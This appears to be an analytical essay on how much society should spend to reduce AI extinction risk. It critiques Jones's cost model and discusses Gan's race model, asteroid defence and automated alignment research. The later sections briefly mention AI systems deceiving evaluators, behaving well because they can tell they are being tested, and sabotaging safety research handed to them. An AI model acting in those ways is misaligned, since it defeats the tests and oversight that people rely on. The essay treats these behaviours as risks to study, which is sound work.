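The baseline seems to contain a mistake. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP and removes two-thirds of the removable risk. But by Jones's own estimate, removing all of that risk is worth only 0.6 years of GDP, so society would pay 1.6 years of GDP for a benefit worth about 0.4.

The model calculates the fall in risk from ten years of spending but subtracts only one year of that spending from consumption. If we subtract all ten years, the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best baseline spending is zero. If we instead treat the 15.8% as a single payment, it removes only about a tenth of the removable risk, and the best amount is again zero.

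In slides from August 2025, Jones calls mitigation a "one-time investment" but keeps the same model and results. The abstract of the published chapter repeats the main claims, and Gilson still reported the 8% average in January 2026. None of these sources explains the mismatch.

The table shows some cases from Jones's March 2025 draft. The last column is a recalculation that includes every year of cost.

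| Case | Jones's best spending, share of GDP a year | Removable risk removed | Safety bought by the first dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 67% | $0.42 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 44% | $0.21 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 80% | $0.85 |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 15% | $0.14 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5% | 87% | $0.98 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 87% | $1.55 |

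The first dollar is worth spending only in the last row, where the best amount falls from 29.5% of GDP a year to about 5%. In the random simulations, the same correction would raise the share of cases with zero spending from a third to roughly 85%.

The simpler 1.8% result also shrinks, but it still supports much more safety spending. In dollars, it is 0.01 × 1% × $10 million, or $1,000 per person. If that has to cover the whole decade, each American should pay $100 a year, or about $34 billion a year in total. This is a ninth of Gilson's $310 billion, but more than 300 times the estimated $100 million spent on safety worldwide in 2024.

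### An effectiveness that nobody has measured

After the correction, the recommended spending is $34 billion a year in one version of the calculation and zero in the other. The versions differ mainly in how effective they assume the spending is, and Jones has no data for either assumption. Jones's slides from July 2025 reach the same 1.8% by assuming ten times the effectiveness and a tenth of the risk. Jones ends the slides by asking what evidence there is on the effectiveness of mitigation spending.

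Lashkari noticed the same gap in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, where he put two question marks over the step that uses the 0.01. He also doubted that mitigation and AI development are separate choices, because most proposals for reducing the risk would change how companies develop AI. For example, a rule that delays a dangerous model might need little public spending but could cost its developer billions of dollars in lost sales.

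The baseline assumption looks very pessimistic about small amounts of spending. It implies that spending $1 billion on safety would lower a 1% risk of extinction to 0.99999%. That could be right if almost all safety research is useless. But if the $1 billion paid for one method that removed a hundredth of the risk, the risk would fall to 0.99%, a reduction about a thousand times as large.

The correction also counts only the benefit to Americans. The United States makes up roughly a quarter of the world economy, so if we value lives in proportion to income, the benefit to the whole world is about four times as large. The first dollar in the baseline would then buy about $1.70 of safety instead of 42 cents. A donor who cares about everyone could therefore reasonably fund work that a government counting only its own citizens would reject.

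### The best total and the next dollar

A donor could know the best total to spend and still not know what the next dollar would do. In Jones's table, making mitigation more effective more than doubles the good done by the first dollar, but it lowers the best spending from 15.8% of GDP to 12.5%, because society can achieve most of the possible risk reduction with less money.

The difference is even clearer under the 0.01 rule. Suppose safety spending stays at $100 million a year, or $1 billion over a decade, and the rule holds at that low level. Raising spending by 1%, or $10 million, would lower the risk from 1% to 0.9999%, so each extra $1 million would lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 million. At $10 million a life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so that $1 million would produce $340 million of benefit. The best level of spending under this rule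 is only $34 billion a year, far below the original baseline, but at $100 million a year the next dollar would still produce $340 of benefit.

The next dollar can also be worth very little even when the ideal total spending is large. A town might need a $50 million flood wall, but a wall that stops halfway across the valley won't keep any water out. Some safety projects may work like this. A secure data centre for testing dangerous models is of little use until somebody has paid for all of the security.

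### What if every developer spent more on safety?

Gan's race model describes how the returns fall as developers spend more. If each company uses a share s of its computing power for safety research instead of the usual 5%, it learns about safety at

**0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 5%)**

times the normal speed. Half of the normal learning needs no dedicated computing, and the other half has diminishing returns. Raising the safety share from 5% to 25% therefore makes learning only 1.62 times as fast.

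| Computing used for safety | Speed of safety learning | Computing used for capabilities research when racing | Risk when racing | Risk under a common rule on research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 1.21 | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 1.62 | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

When safety research gets between 5% and 10% of computing, each extra percentage point lowers the risk by 1.5 points. Between 10% and 25%, each extra point lowers it by only 0.9 points. Faster racing also cancels part of the benefit.

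The racing companies in the last row use a quarter of their computing for safety and three-quarters for capabilities research, which leaves nothing for customers. This happens because Gan's model assigns no value to serving customers. Real companies need the revenue, so if they had to use a quarter of their computing for safety, they would probably take some of it from capabilities research, and the risk might fall further than the table shows.

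A shared rule on capabilities research lowers the risk far more than extra safety work does. With the normal 5% safety share, the rule lowers the risk to 5.8%, while a fivefold increase in the safety share without the rule leaves it at 53.6%. Safety research can still be a good use of a donor's money, because no donor can impose such a rule, but what it can achieve is limited while the companies keep racing.

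We can roughly estimate the cost of the first step in the table. At constant computing prices, half of one developer's computing costs about $61 billion over Gan's 18 months, as in the earlier calculation of arrival dates. Another 5% of computing would cost about $6 billion for each company, or $18 billion for all three. That spending would lower the risk by 7.5 percentage points, or about 4 in a million for each $1 million. This assumes that all the money is additional and that outside researchers are as productive as the developers' own.

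### A comparison with asteroids

Governments have already paid to reduce one small risk of extinction, that of an asteroid impact, and the amount they spent offers a useful comparison. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) looks at American spending on asteroid defence, which includes finding asteroids and testing how to deflect them. In 2022, NASA changed the path of a harmless asteroid by hitting it with a spacecraft.

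Chevalier puts the chance of an asteroid devastating the United States at about 2.4 in a million each year. She guesses that this work has permanently halved it, which lowers the risk over ten years by 12 in a million. She generously puts the cost at $3 billion, or about $0.75 million per expected American life saved. That is a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method would use. The spending was therefore a bargain, and she concludes that the country probably spends too little on this work.

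The table compares the different assumptions about what $1 million achieves.

| Basis of the estimate | Risk at the start | $1 million lowers the chance by | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's baseline, first dollars | 1% | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 90 million |
| Jones's 0.01 rule, at $100 million a year | 1% | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gan's model, safety share from 5% to 10% | 75% | 1 in 240,000 | 1 in 180,000 |
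| Asteroid defence | 0.0024% | 1 in 250 million | 1 in 6,000 |

For AI, estimates of the share of the risk removed vary by a factor of almost a thousand. The two middle rows are fairly close, but their agreement is weak evidence for either because both start from guesses. AI safety is probably harder than asteroid defence because nobody can yet test whether a method would control an AI much smarter than people, whereas engineers know what a successful deflection looks like and can practise it on a harmless asteroid.

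Chevalier nevertheless says Jones's main conclusion, that society should invest significantly in reducing AI risk, "seems incontrovertible". She is less hopeful that governments will do it. Safety research in one country protects people everywhere, so each country has a reason to let others pay. Voters also find it hard to judge whether a government is spending enough on a danger whose probability people disagree about.

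### Is the field short of money, people or computing?

A safety project needs staff, money and computing power, and the scarcest of these limits its progress. Suppose a group has ten researchers but only enough computing power for five of them to run experiments. Spending another $1 million on computing power might nearly double the group's output, while spending it on salaries would add more researchers waiting for computing power. Extra computing power would add nothing at a group with idle machines and unfilled posts.

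The evidence about which shortage matters most comes mainly from individual cases. A donation could not have fixed the chip shortage at OpenAI's superalignment team, because the company was choosing how to divide its own computing power. Anthropic's transfer of 150 product engineers suggests that a company can find skilled people quickly when it wants to, at least for work its existing engineers can do.

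Money could do more for small research groups outside the companies, if a funder can tell which groups are able to use it. These groups can't move staff from a product team, and a few million dollars of computing may be more than their whole budget.

Funders can review their past grants to check whether a group hired the people it promised to hire and whether developers adopted its methods. They can't count catastrophes that didn't happen, so someone still has to judge how much a method lowers the risk. The people best placed to judge often work for the group or its funder.

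### AI systems that do safety research

If AI systems can do safety research themselves, a shortage of researchers matters less, and donors can buy more safety work by paying for computing. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether AI systems can do this. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an AI agent that retrains language models to fix safety problems with very little human help. The agent reduced political bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

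In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) studied a more open problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. People may face this problem if they have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 closed 97% of the performance gap in five days, while human researchers closed 23% in seven. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost $18,000, about $22 an hour.

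In a larger study that followed in August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents to work on reducing ten kinds of model misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting harmful answers. The agents proposed training methods and data, tried them on a model, and used its scores on several safety tests to improve the next attempt. They also had to preserve most of the model's general ability.

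The best methods reduced all ten problems. They also worked on a test the agents had not used during their search, in long simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents trained.

Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to design a method for the same tests, and their methods did worse than the agents' best ones. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while the researchers closed 20%. For example, a model that started at 40 points out of 100 would reach 91 with the agents' method and 52 with the researchers'.

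The comparison favours the agents, because they could test and revise their methods while the people had only one attempt. A researcher who could run dozens of experiments would surely have done better than 20%. But in real safety work, much of the agents' value is that they can run many experiments cheaply. The study also found that giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results, so the researchers' experience seems to have added little on these problems.

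The agents cost about $4 an hour, but *Good Ideas Are Already Abundant* (2026), a commentary on the study, points out that this covers only running Claude. It leaves out the chips that trained the test models, so it isn't comparable with the $150 an hour for human researchers. If those chips cost another $50 an hour, for example, an agent would be about three times cheaper than a person, not almost forty times.

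### Problems without a good test

The August study worked because researchers already had tests for deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. Another version of the paper has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). When such tests exist, an agent can try hundreds of methods and use the scores to see which ones work. It has much less guidance when people can't agree on what success would look like, as with a model that behaves well in every test because it can tell it is being tested.

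The same problem affects attempts to hand over most safety research to AI. Under one such plan, each generation of AI helps make the next one safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) acknowledges that the AI might sabotage the work, or try honestly and fail to find a solution, but focuses on the less obvious danger that the research could look convincing and contain a serious mistake that neither people nor AI notice. Developers would then be confident that the next system was safe when it wasn't.

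More computing power doesn't necessarily fix such a mistake. If nine independent reviewers each have a 50% chance of missing an error, the chance that all of them miss it is 1 in 512. But if the reviewers are nine copies of the same model with the same blind spot, the chance may still be close to 50%. Paying for a hundred copies would then increase confidence in the review but add little safety.

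The results so far therefore support funding more automated research on problems that people can already measure. They provide much less evidence about whether this research would help prevent the catastrophes donors worry about most. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that Claude is a good researcher, so independent tests would be valuable.

### What happens when safety research gets cheaper?

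Cheap automated research could reduce how much a donation adds, because a developer is more likely to fix sycophancy and jailbreaks itself if the work costs a few dollars an hour. A donor might do more by paying people to build a test for a failure that nobody can measure yet, since any company could then use its own AI agents to work on that failure.

Better AI also speeds up capabilities research. In Gan's main scenario, capabilities research becomes ten times as productive as AI advances, while the productivity of safety research stays the same. This assumption is too pessimistic if AI agents can do both kinds of work. If safety research were twice as productive throughout, the risk would fall from 75% to 32% if the speed of development didn't change. But the companies would again race faster, raising their research share from 50% to 95%, so the risk would fall only to 44%. That is a larger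 improvement than Gan gets from raising the safety share to 25%.

If agents keep improving, a donor may also be tempted to wait. Suppose the amount of safety research that $1 million buys doubles every year. A donor who waited two years could then buy four times as much, not counting investment returns. The case for waiting is stronger if most of the danger comes late. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three of its 18 months, and anything researchers learn before then lowers the risk in those months.

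But three months is very little time to choose projects, get chips and check the results, and developers would be competing for the same chips. Some work can't wait for better agents, because it takes years no matter how much computing is available. Training people who can recognise a convincing but mistaken safety argument is probably the clearest example. A donor could pay for that training and for better tests now, and save some money for agents later.
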